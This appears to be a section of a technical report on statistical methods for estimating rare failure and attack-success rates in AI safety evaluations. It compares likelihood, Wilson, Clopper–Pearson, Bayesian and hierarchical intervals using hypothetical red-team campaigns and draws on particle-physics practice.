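Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are asymmetric because of how they test each possible rate. Particle physicists usually take the asymmetry from the likelihood curve, and many of their results have a larger error on one side than the other. The ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN measured the width of the Higgs boson as 4.5 (+3.3, −2.5) and 3.2 (+2.4, −1.7) MeV, respectively. Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev (2025) quote these results in *Asymmetric Errors* and propose rules for handling such errors, because they found no consistent procedure in the field.

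Barlow and colleagues write only about physics, so applying their approach to attack success rates extends their argument. The same mathematics applies because counts of rare decays and rare jailbreaks have the same kind of likelihood.

### Reading the limits off the curve

The analyst starts with the logarithm of the likelihood. For campaign B it is

ln L(p) = 2 ln p + 198 ln(1 − p)

This curve peaks at p = 1%, where its value is −11.20. For a 95% interval, the analyst subtracts 1.92 from that value and finds the two rates at which the curve equals −13.12. These rates, 0.17% and 3.06%, are the endpoints of the interval. For a 68% interval, the analyst subtracts 0.5 instead.

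Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, give the condition for any binomial count. At the 95% level, the interval consists of all rates p for which

k ln(p̂/p) + (n − k) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.92

The limits have no simple formula, but software finds them quickly.

Campaign A is easier. With k = 0 only the second term remains, and the log-likelihood is n ln(1 − p), which has its maximum of zero at p = 0. The interval therefore starts at zero, and its upper limit is the rate at which n ln(1 − p) = −1.92. Dividing by n and taking exponentials gives

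p = 1 − exp(−1.92/n)

For 200 attempts this is 0.96%.

| Drop from the maximum | Nominal level | Campaign A (0 of 200) | Campaign B (2 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 0% to 0.25% | 0.45% to 1.87% |
| 1.92 | 95% | 0% to 0.96% | 0.17% to 3.06% |

Barlow and colleagues illustrate the method with a Poisson count. The Poisson distribution describes events that have many opportunities to happen but seldom do, and it is almost the same as the binomial when n is large and p is small. Its only parameter is the expected count a, which corresponds to np. If a physicist observes five events, the log-likelihood is 5 ln a − a plus a constant. It peaks at a = 5 and falls by 0.5 at a = 3.08 and a = 7.58, so the physicist reports 5 (+2.58, −1.92). (The log-likelihood drop for a 95% interval is also 1.92, but this is a coincidence.) An evaluator who saw five successes in 10,000 attempts could divide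 the count and its errors by 10,000 and report 0.050% (+0.026, −0.019) at the 68% level.

### Why the drops are 0.5 and 1.92

For a normally distributed measurement with standard error σ, the log-likelihood is exactly a parabola:

ln L(p) = ln L(p̂) − (p − p̂)²/(2σ²)

The log-likelihood curve is 1/2 below its peak at one σ from the peak, and 1.96²/2, or 1.92, below it at 1.96σ. These drops give the usual 68% and 95% intervals. *Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019) uses a drop of 2 for 95%, which corresponds to 2σ.

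Most log-likelihood curves are not exact parabolas. The justification for using the same drops anyway is a theorem that Wilks proved in 1938, which *A crash course on data analysis in asteroseismology* (2011) summarises for astronomers. For a single unknown rate, it concerns the quantity

W = 2 × [ln L(p̂) − ln L(p)]

where p is the true rate. W differs from one campaign to the next because the count does. As the sample grows, the distribution of W approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. Such a square is below 1 in 68% of cases and below 3.84, or 1.96², in 95%. In a large campaign, the log-likelihood at the true rate is therefore within 1.92 of the maximum about 95% of the time.

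The theorem works because more data make the peak narrower, until only the part of the curve close to the peak matters, and there a smooth curve is nearly a parabola. For a binomial count, the best-fitting parabola at the peak has σ = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is the Wald standard error. The Wald interval is therefore the likelihood interval computed from this parabola instead of the real curve. The parabola is a poor substitute in campaign B, where at the Wald upper limit of 2.38% it is 1.92 below its peak but the real curve is only 1.05 below.

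The relevant measure of sample size is again the number of successes. Barlow and colleagues simulated pairs of Poisson counts with an expected value of 5 and used Wilks' theorem to test whether the two counts agreed. The statistic was slightly too high on average, but the discrepancy faded when they repeated the simulation with expected values of 10, 20 and 30. Campaigns with two successes or none are well below that range.

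The theorem does not justify the interval for campaign A. The log-likelihood has its maximum at the edge of the possible range and falls from there in an almost straight line, with a slope of −200. A parabola does not approximate this shape, so there is no basis for matching a drop of 1.92 to 95% confidence. Cousins and colleagues warn that the conditions of the theorem fail at rates of 0 and 1.

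The resulting upper limit is too low for 95% confidence. At a true rate of 0.96%, a campaign of 200 attempts would end without a success 15% of the time, so if a model's rate were slightly higher, the interval would miss it about 15% of the time. The log-likelihood has to fall by 3.0 to reach the exact one-sided limit of 1.5%, and by 3.7 to reach the exact two-sided limit of 1.8%. A developer who wrote "below 0.96% with 95% confidence" after campaign A would overstate the evidence.

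The interval contains every rate that makes the observed count at least 1/6.8 as probable as the best-fitting rate does, since exp(1.92) is about 6.8. This interpretation requires no theorem and holds for any sample size, including campaign A's. However, it describes only how well different rates explain the data, and doesn't justify attaching a percentage of confidence to the interval.

### Barlow's test of the method

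Physicists have a looser argument for using the same drops when samples are small, which Barlow (2004) describes in *A Note on Δ ln L = -1/2 Errors*. Even if the log-likelihood is not a parabola in the rate, it might be one in some transformed version of the rate. The analyst could then read off symmetric errors on the transformed scale and convert them back. Changing the scale moves the points of the curve sideways without changing their heights, so the converted limits are the points where the original curve has dropped by 1/2, and the analyst can find them without knowing the transformation.

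Barlow called this justification "somewhat non-rigorous" and compared the resulting errors with exact ones. For five events, the exact 68% errors are +3.38 and −2.16, while the likelihood gives +2.58 and −1.92. For two events, the exact errors are +2.64 and −1.29, while the likelihood gives +1.77 and −1.10. Some of the difference arises because exact intervals are conservative for whole-number counts. But Barlow also found differences of around 10% when estimating a particle's lifetime from ten decays, where the data are continuous. He concluded that the method's accuracy was "poor".

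He also explained why. Suppose the estimate â is normally distributed around the true value a, with a standard deviation σ(a) that depends on a. The log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is then

ln L(a) = −(a − â)²/(2σ(a)²) − ln σ(a)

The correct 68% limits are where the first term equals −1/2. The likelihood method uses the sum of both terms, and the second shifts the limits. For rare failures, the standard deviation grows with the rate, so the second term makes the curve fall faster above the peak and lowers the upper limit.

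For binomial counts, σ(p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so keeping only the first term gives (p − p̂)² = z²p(1 − p)/n at the limits, which is Wilson's equation. By Barlow's reasoning, Wilson's interval should therefore be more accurate than the likelihood interval. For campaign B, its upper limit is 3.57% instead of 3.06%. Twenty-one years later, Barlow and colleagues still describe the likelihood method as an approximation, but say its use in particle physics is "essentially universal".

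### Changing scales and multiplying likelihoods

Even if likelihood intervals are less accurate than Wilson's, they never include impossible rates, because the likelihood is defined only for rates between 0 and 1. After even one success they also exclude zero, since the log-likelihood goes to minus infinity as the rate approaches zero.

Likelihood-based intervals also give consistent answers on every scale. On the log-odds scale, campaign B's interval runs from −6.39 to −3.46, and converting these limits back to rates gives 0.17% and 3.06% again. The normal approximation is not consistent in this way. Its upper limit for campaign B was 2.4% when calculated on the rate scale but 3.9% when calculated on the log-odds scale and converted back. A developer who prefers to report how many attempts an attacker needs per success can take reciprocals of the likelihood limits, which gives a range of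 33 to about 600 attempts, with a best estimate of 100.

These are good reasons to give up the Wald interval, but Wilson and exact intervals stay between 0 and 1 and convert consistently too. The distinctive advantage of the likelihood is that it makes combining independent data simple. The probability of two independent results is the product of their probabilities, so their likelihoods multiply and their log-likelihoods add. If campaigns A and B had tested the same model under the same conditions, the joint likelihood would be

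(1 − p)²⁰⁰ × p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ = p²(1 − p)³⁹⁸

This is the likelihood for two successes in 400 attempts, as it should be. Barlow (2004) points out in *Asymmetric Statistical Errors* that with more than two results, the order in which they are combined makes no difference. Two Wilson intervals cannot be multiplied in this way.

Physicists rely on this property for far more complicated measurements. In *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026), the ATLAS experiment multiplies the likelihood functions of its input analyses. If the same source of error affects several analyses, it appears in each of their functions as the same unknown quantity, so each analysis helps to estimate it for the others. *VERaiPHY* (2026), which covers statistical methods for AI in physics, recommends combining likelihoods over averaging published estimates, because the estimates alone may lose information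 about non-normal shapes. An evaluator could treat a judge shared by several safety campaigns the way ATLAS treats a shared source of error.

### Spread errors and inference errors

An asymmetric error bar can describe either the spread of results around a known true value or the range of true values that are plausible given a result. For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, both are symmetric and have the same width, so experimenters seldom need to say which one they mean.

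Barlow and colleagues use a deliberately exaggerated example to show how much the meanings can differ. A measuring device reads too low half the time and too high the other half. The low errors follow one half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the high errors follow one half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5. If the device shows 11.7, someone describing the spread of its readings would write 11.7 (+5.0, −1.0), because readings stray further upwards than downwards.

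The asymmetry is reversed for the true value. If the reading of 11.7 is too low, it is probably off by no more than about 1, so the true value is unlikely to be far above 12.7. If the reading is too high, it may be off by 5, so the true value could be as low as 6.7. The correct inference is therefore 11.7 (+1.0, −5.0). A reader who mistook the first error bar for this one would look for the true value on the wrong side of 11.7.

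Confusing the two kinds of error is less risky for counts of rare failures, because both are larger on the upper side, but they still differ. An evaluator can easily confuse them when using the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. This variation is a spread error. Barlow and colleagues quote the statistician Peter Hall, who wrote that using it directly as a confidence interval "amounts to looking up the wrong tables backwards".

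For campaign B, a bootstrap sample consists of 200 draws from 198 failed attacks and two successful ones. The middle 95% of samples contain zero to five successes, which gives a range of 0% to 2.5% (own arithmetic). This range describes what other campaigns might find if the true rate were 1%. As an interval for the true rate, it wrongly includes zero and ends well below the likelihood limit of 3.06%. For campaign A, every bootstrap sample contains zero successes, so the range has no width.

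### When the asymmetry matters

Barlow and colleagues warn that asymmetric errors cause considerable technical and conceptual trouble, and they advise physicists to ignore small asymmetries where they legitimately can. In his lectures, Barlow gives the example of 4.56 (+1.61, −1.59), which he would report as 4.6 ± 1.6.

For rare failures, the number of successes determines whether the asymmetry is small. The 68% likelihood errors on a count of k are close to √k + 1/3 upwards and √k − 1/3 downwards (own arithmetic). They always differ by about two thirds of an event, which matters less as √k grows. With 100 successes the errors are +10.3 and −9.7, and writing ±10 does no harm. With 25 they are +5.3 and −4.7. With the two successes of campaign B, the upper error is 1.6 times the lower one at the 68% level and 2.5 times at the 95% level, which is too large an asymmetry to ignore when reporting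 rates based on a handful of successes.

When the asymmetry is large, Barlow and colleagues think it is best to publish the full likelihood function, or at least to describe it more fully than two error values can. Otherwise, anyone reusing a result has to guess the likelihood curve from three numbers, the estimate and its two errors. *Systematic Bayesian Evaluation of Resonance Parameters in 19Ne* (2025), a nuclear physics study, reconstructs likelihoods this way from published branching ratios, the fractions of decays that take a particular route. Infinitely many curves pass through the same three points, and the approximate formulas for choosing one can disagree badly when the asymmetry is large.

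### Publishing k and n

An evaluator who reports "2 of 200" has published the full likelihood, in less space than an error bar takes, because the binomial likelihood pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ depends on the data only through the number of failures k and the number of trials n. Physicists may need a large data file to publish a full likelihood.

Readers can use those two numbers to compute any of the intervals described so far, one-sided or two-sided, at any level, even if they disagree with the evaluator's choice of method. They can also multiply the likelihood by their own prior, or combine the campaign with a comparable one without guessing the shape of the likelihood curve.

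A rate with an error bar gives readers much less information. For example, the refusal rate for Claude Fable 5 is given as 0.01% ± 0.01%. If the ± is the half-width of a 95% Wald interval, one refusal in 15,000 requests and 30 refusals in 210,000 would both round to this result. The likelihood interval would run from 0.0004% to 0.029% in the first case, a factor of about 77, and from 0.010% to 0.020% in the second, a factor of two (own arithmetic).

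Reporting the sample size beside a rounded percentage doesn't always let readers recover the number of successes. A rate of 0.1% in 1,482 samples, as in AISI's sabotage test of Opus 5, could mean one success or two.

The counts should appear alongside an interval, with its method and level stated, because many readers will never calculate one themselves. If there is room for only one, the counts are more useful, because a reader can calculate the interval from them but often can't do the reverse.

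The argument depends on the binomial model. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, a single scenario produced every success, so a realistic model would give each scenario its own rate, and the totals would not determine the likelihood. Publishing the full information would then require a 14-row table with k and n for each scenario. With several hundred prompts, the table would belong in a data file, which would still be small by the standards of particle physics.

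## The case for Bayesian and hierarchical models

The counts for each of the 14 computer-use scenarios don't show how much can be inferred about one scenario from the results in the others. Bayesian statisticians argue that anyone who analyses small, grouped data has to make some assumption about this, and should put it in an explicit model that others can criticise. The assumption is easy to overlook with simpler methods. For example, calculating a single Wilson interval from the pooled counts means assuming that all 14 scenarios are equally vulnerable.

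### The posterior for one campaign

For a single success rate, the usual prior is a beta distribution. Its density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

where a and b are positive numbers that the analyst chooses. Multiplying this by the likelihood pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ adds the exponents:

pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n), so a and b work like imaginary successes and failures, much as in the Agresti–Coull adjustment. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the same calculation to graded outcomes, such as refusal, partial help and full help, by replacing the beta prior with its equivalent for several categories, the Dirichlet prior.

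A uniform prior has a = b = 1 and makes all rates equally probable. For campaign A, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds p is then (1 − p)²⁰¹, and setting this to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 1.82%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit comes from the same equation with 200 in place of 201. For any count, the upper limit under a uniform prior equals the exact limit for the same number of successes and one extra failed attack, so a regulator who distrusts priors would get nearly the same bound from the exact method.

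The other common choice is the Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½. It gives the same answers whether the analyst works with rates or log-odds, and it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1.

| Prior | Campaign A (0 of 200) | Campaign B (2 of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.013% to 1.82% | 0.31% to 3.55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.0002% to 1.25% | 0.21% to 3.17% |

These intervals leave 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side, so even campaign A has a lower limit above zero. Campaign A's highest-density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability, runs from zero to 1.48% under the uniform prior and from zero to 0.95% under the Jeffreys prior.

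The analyst can also calculate the probability that a rate is below some threshold. After campaign A, the probability of a rate below 1% is 87% under the uniform prior and 96% under the Jeffreys prior.

### Why the prior matters most at zero

Switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper limit by 31% for campaign A but only 11% for campaign B. Near zero, the posterior's shape depends on the exponent a + k − 1, where k is the number of successful attacks and a is set by the prior (1 for uniform, 1/2 for Jeffreys). In campaign B, k is 2, so the data contribute more to the exponent than either prior does. In campaign A, k is 0, so the prior alone determines the shape near zero, and the 200 failed attacks only determine how quickly the curve falls at higher rates.

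Failed attacks also provide little evidence about rates far below 1/n. At a rate of 0.001%, campaign A's likelihood is 99.8% of its maximum, so the campaign barely changes the relative probability of 0.001% and zero. Under the assumptions in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), shifting belief towards safety by a factor of two takes 138 attempts when the harm rate in question is 1%, and 138,629 when it is 0.001%.

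### Whether a uniform prior is neutral

A uniform prior on the failure rate gives a rate above 50% the same probability as a rate below 50%, and a rate below 1% a probability of only 1%. Few developers would believe this about a safeguard they were about to release. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, defend uniform priors by the principle of maximum entropy, under which an analyst without further information assumes as little as possible. They were ranking models by capability, with reference models that scored from 14% to 82%, so a uniform prior was reasonable. For rare failures, an analyst could just as well claim not to know the rate's order of magnitude. A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the rate, from one in a million to one, gives a rate below 1% a probability of two thirds.

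For campaign A, the uniform prior's upward push on the estimated rate is harmless, because the upper limit ends up close to the exact one. The push matters more when an analyst applies the prior separately to many groups. In the computer-use test, the prior would add one imaginary success to each of the 14 scenarios, compared with 11 real successes across all of them. The estimated average rate would rise from 0.39% to 0.88% (own arithmetic).

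Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, agree that a uniform prior is often hard to defend. They prefer mildly informative priors based on earlier results, for example from models by the same developer. They answer the objection that this is subjective by saying that the analyst states the prior openly, so other researchers can criticize it. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the prior and judges whether the results look plausible.

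A sensitivity check repeats the analysis with several priors. The table adds two priors with a mean failure rate of 0.5%, one with the weight of 200 attempts and the other with the weight of 20.

| Prior (a, b) | Upper limit for A | Upper limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 1.82% | 3.55% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25% | 3.17% |
| Informative, weight 200 (1, 199) | 0.92% | 1.80% |
| Informative, weight 20 (0.1, 19.9) | 0.44% | 2.60% |

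The upper limits differ by a factor of about four for campaign A and two for campaign B. The prior with the weight of only 20 attempts gives the lowest limit for campaign A. It is equivalent to a tenth of a success in those 20 attempts, so most of its probability lies very close to zero, and campaign A had no successes to raise the estimate. An analyst therefore can't judge a prior's influence by its total weight alone.

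Sensitivity checks therefore reveal the problem at k = 0 but can't solve it. Somebody still has to choose between 1.82% and 0.44%, and a developer has an interest in the lower figure. Data from earlier models may not settle the choice either. A prior centred on the success rate of browser attacks against Opus 4.8 would have been more than eight times too high for Opus 5. An informative prior that understated the rate by the same factor would be dangerous. For a public safety claim about one campaign, the uniform prior is the safer default, and a developer who wants a tighter bound should publish the earlier counts that justify it.

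### The beta-binomial model

The stronger argument for Bayesian methods is that when data are grouped, much of the prior can be estimated from the groups themselves. In a beta-binomial model, each prompt, scenario or campaign j has its own success probability θⱼ. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters μφ and (1 − μ)φ, and the count in each group is binomial, given its θⱼ. The average rate across groups is μ, and φ measures how similar the groups are. All groups have nearly the same rate when φ is very large, and most have rates close to 0 or 1 when it is small.

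Averaging over the possible values of θⱼ gives the probability of k successes in a group of n trials:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + μφ, n − k + (1 − μ)φ) / B(μφ, (1 − μ)φ)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to one. If the analyst knows μ and φ, the estimate for group j is the posterior mean from before:

(kⱼ + μφ)/(nⱼ + φ)

This is a weighted average of the group's own rate, with weight nⱼ/(nⱼ + φ), and the common rate μ. Statisticians call it partial pooling because it lies between analysing each group alone (no pooling) and adding up all the counts as if the groups were identical (complete pooling).

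Suppose that a third, shorter campaign C had 2 successes in 50 attempts, and take μ = 1% and φ = 200. The common distribution contributes two imaginary successes and 198 imaginary failures to each campaign. Campaign A's estimate rises from 0% to 2/400, or 0.5%, campaign B's stays at 4/400, or 1%, and campaign C's falls from 4% to 4/250, or 1.6%. Campaign C's estimate moves furthest because 50 attempts are weak evidence that its rate is unusual. Its 95% interval is 1.2% to 13.5% under a separate uniform prior, and partial pooling narrows this to between 0.4% and 3.5%.

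*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for evaluations with many prompts, especially when some prompts have far more trials than others. The benefit depends on whether the groups are comparable. If campaign C had used a new kind of attack, pulling its 4% towards the results of older attacks could hide a real weakness.

In practice, the analyst doesn't know μ and φ. A full hierarchical model gives them priors too and averages over their plausible values, usually by computer simulation.

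### HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues developed the HiBayES framework for this purpose at AISI. It models the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, such as those of the model under test, the subject area and the individual task, and partially pools estimates across related groups. It can use a binomial or beta-binomial distribution for the counts. It also estimates how well competing statistical models would predict new data.

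Luettgau and colleagues tried a hierarchical model on ordinary capability tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all questions would be 78% (own arithmetic), closer to the reasoning rate because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two rates. This is a sensible summary if coding and reasoning matter equally, but an analyst could also weight the domains equally without a hierarchical model.

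The paper also describes conventional error bars as much narrower than those from HiBayES, but its conventional bars show one standard error while its HiBayES bars show 95% intervals. With thousands of questions, the two methods give nearly the same 95% intervals: HiBayES gives 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, and the Wald method would give about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85% (own arithmetic).

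Conventional t-tests and HiBayES also agreed when Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Both methods detected differences on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a reading test. HiBayES also estimated how large the differences were.

The framework made more difference on GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks, each attempted ten times by each model. Agents tended to pass a task every time or fail it every time, which a binomial model with similar rates across tasks cannot explain. The beta-binomial model fitted better. It also indicated that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also found that a beta-binomial model fitted better on the AIME 2025 maths problems and on Toolathlon. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods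 had substantially understated the uncertainty.

One of the framework's decision rules is unsafe for rare failures. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two models perform equivalently if the narrower highest-density interval lies inside the wider one. After ten attempts without a success, a uniform prior gives an interval from 0% to 24%, which contains campaign B's interval. Under this rule, the two models would count as equivalent because one of them was tested with only ten attempts.

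### NIST's models and a biology trial

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for generalised linear mixed models. These are hierarchical regression models, which analysts can fit with or without Bayesian priors. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on all similar questions.

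In the computer-use test, the ordinary standard error is about right for conclusions about the 14 tested scenarios alone. The clustered standard error, which is three times as large, is appropriate for generalizing to a wider population of scenarios.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, one of the three, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the questions, and NIST claims it only when the statistical model describes the data well. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In a safety test, this could show whether a 1% failure rate comes from a few vulnerable prompts or from occasional failures across all prompts.

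Researchers have also applied hierarchical models to safety data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on five tasks. The researchers fitted models that treated the tasks independently and others that partially pooled them, and included differences in participants' skill. They chose a model that pooled across tasks, using leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each observation from the rest. Comparing models this way is better than assuming that pooling is appropriate, although with very few successes even this test may not distinguish between them.

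### Costs of a hierarchical analysis

The analyst has to choose the groups, the distribution of rates across them and a prior for every unknown quantity. Settings that are reasonable for one kind of test can be badly wrong for another. In the HiBayES example with coding and reasoning questions, the priors put the probability of an overall rate below 1% at well under one in a thousand (own arithmetic). Under these priors, the log-odds also typically vary between domains by only about 0.1, which for rare failures is a difference of about 10% in the rate. The thousands of answers in that example were enough to outweigh the priors, but the data from campaigns A, B and C would not be. A prior predictive check would expose the problem.

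Three campaigns also contain very little information about how much campaigns differ. The table shows the estimates for three values of φ, with μ fixed at 1%, and how well each value fits the counts.

| | φ = 20 | φ = 200 | Identical campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign A (0 of 200) | 0.09% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Campaign B (2 of 200) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Campaign C (2 of 50) | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Likelihood relative to φ = 200 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.76 |

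The likelihoods differ by less than a factor of two, while the estimate for campaign C triples and the one for campaign A changes elevenfold. The prior on φ therefore largely determines how much the model pools. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than clustered bootstrap estimates. That stability is useful, but a strong but wrong prior also produces stable estimates.

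Hierarchical models don't guarantee coverage either. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) simulates the pooling of guesses from language models. Its nominal 90% intervals kept their coverage when the analyst knew the true variation between groups, but coverage fell as low as 68% when the analyst had to estimate that variation from only two groups. The paper also notes that no pooling method can remove an error common to all groups. If every campaign overlooks the same kind of attack, pooling their results makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

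A 95% credible interval for a single campaign contains the true rate 95% of the time on average if the rates vary as the prior assumes, but its coverage at a particular rate can be much lower. If the true rate is just above the Jeffreys limit of 1.25%, about 8% of campaigns with 200 attempts end without a success, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. With the informative prior whose limit is 0.44%, 41% of campaigns miss a true rate just above that limit in the same way. A regulator who accepts such a prior should therefore ask the developer to show the interval's coverage at unacceptable failure rates as well as at the rates the developer expects.

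## How the intervals perform with zero, one or two events

If the attempts in a campaign are independent, we can calculate any method's coverage at any failure rate. The table gives the two-sided 95% intervals for campaigns A and B and for the result between them, one success in 200 attempts (own arithmetic).

| Method | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.5% to 1.5% | −0.4% to 2.4% |
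| Agresti–Coull | −0.4% to 2.3% | −0.2% to 3.1% | 0.06% to 3.9% |
| Log-odds, one half added to each side | 0.016% to 3.8% | 0.15% to 3.6% | 0.36% to 4.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.88% | 0.09% to 2.78% | 0.27% to 3.57% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.83% | 0.013% to 2.75% | 0.12% to 3.57% |
| Likelihood | 0% to 0.96% | 0.03% to 2.18% | 0.17% to 3.06% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.013% to 1.82% | 0.12% to 2.74% | 0.31% to 3.55% |
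| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.0002% to 1.25% | 0.05% to 2.31% | 0.21% to 3.17% |

The choice of method matters most when there are no events. With two events, the highest upper limit is less than twice the lowest. With none, it is four times the lowest, even excluding the Wald interval.

### Simulations with independent questions

Bowyer and colleagues tested five methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

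With few questions, the Wald and bootstrap intervals had coverage far below the stated level and were wider than they needed to be for that coverage. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too conservative, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level at every sample size. Coverage approached the stated level for all the methods as the number of questions grew. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

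They show coverage in graphs, but average coverage can be calculated exactly if every true rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Every count of successes from 0 to n is then equally likely too. With three questions, half of the datasets therefore contain either no successes or only successes, and the Wald interval has zero width for all of them. At the 95% level, average coverage is as follows (own arithmetic):

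| Questions | Wald | Wilson | Uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 77% | 95% | 95% | 98% |

The Bayesian intervals have an average coverage of exactly 95% because the simulation draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals use as a prior.

These averages are a poor guide to how a method performs on rare failures. Only about one in 100 rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 is below 1%, so a method could fail badly there without much effect on its average. Bowyer and colleagues also repeated the simulation with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide because their uniform prior didn't match the distribution of these rates, although the problem faded quickly as the datasets grew.

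Bowyer and colleagues also tried fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The 95% rate comes closest to a safety evaluation, because all these methods treat successes and failures symmetrically, so the results also apply to a 5% failure rate. The next table gives the coverage of 95% intervals at that rate, and includes the likelihood interval, which they did not test (own arithmetic).

| Questions | Expected failures | Wald | Wilson | Uniform prior | Likelihood | Clopper–Pearson |
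|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 14% | 86% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 78% | 94% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 5 | 88% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 98% |

Coverage for the two recommended methods falls below 95% in three of the four rows, and only Clopper–Pearson stays above 95% in all four. The Wald interval's coverage is still 88% with 100 questions.

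### Rare categories in text classification

A second simulation study comes from the social sciences, where researchers use language models to sort texts into categories and check a sample by hand. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) tested samples of 10 to 250 independent texts, with true success rates from 50% to 95%. At high success rates and with fewer than 50 texts, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. Clopper–Pearson's coverage was always at least 95%, and the coverage of Wilson and Agresti–Coull stayed close to 95%. Anglin considers all three reasonable and prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity.

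She also simulated intervals for the F1 score when the category contained only 10% of the texts. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to the category) with recall (the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags). A sample of 30 texts contains only about three from the category, so recall depends on those few texts. Binomial formulas do not apply to F1, and researchers often use the bootstrap instead. In samples of 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage.

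Anglin's remedy is to add one imaginary text for each of the four outcomes (correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly ignored and wrongly ignored) before resampling. This raised coverage to about 95% in almost every condition. For a pass-or-fail rate, the equivalent is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Campaign A's bootstrap interval then runs from 0% to 1.5% instead of having no width, and campaign B's runs from 0% to 3.5% (own arithmetic). The upper limits are sensible, but campaign B's interval still includes zero, which is impossible given its two successes.

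### Coverage when almost nothing happens

Neither study gives separate results for failure rates below 5%, and many safeguards fail far less often than that. At such low rates the Poisson approximation makes coverage easy to calculate. If μ = np is the expected number of successes, the probability of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

How an interval performs depends almost entirely on μ, the expected number of events, so performance is nearly the same for a rate of 1% in 200 attempts as for a rate of 0.01% in 20,000. In both cases μ is 2. The limits of each interval can also be written as expected counts, which the analyst divides by the number of attempts, n, to get rates.

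| Successes observed | Wilson | Likelihood | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.84 | 0 to 1.92 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.18 to 5.67 | 0.06 to 4.40 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 7.29 | 0.33 to 6.18 | 0.24 to 7.22 |

Physicists call the Poisson version of Clopper–Pearson the Garwood interval. Porter (2025) compares it with about a dozen alternatives in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* and recommends it.

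Coverage at a given μ is the total probability of all counts whose interval contains μ. Suppose μ is just above 1.92. The likelihood interval for zero successes ends just below μ, the intervals for one to five successes contain it, and the intervals for six or more start above it. The probability of zero successes is 14.7% and that of six or more is 1.4%, which leaves coverage of 84%.

The Wilson interval has a similar dip at a much lower rate. If μ is just below 0.18, the interval for zero successes contains it, but the interval for one success starts above it. Coverage is therefore the probability of zero successes, e^(−0.18), or 84%.

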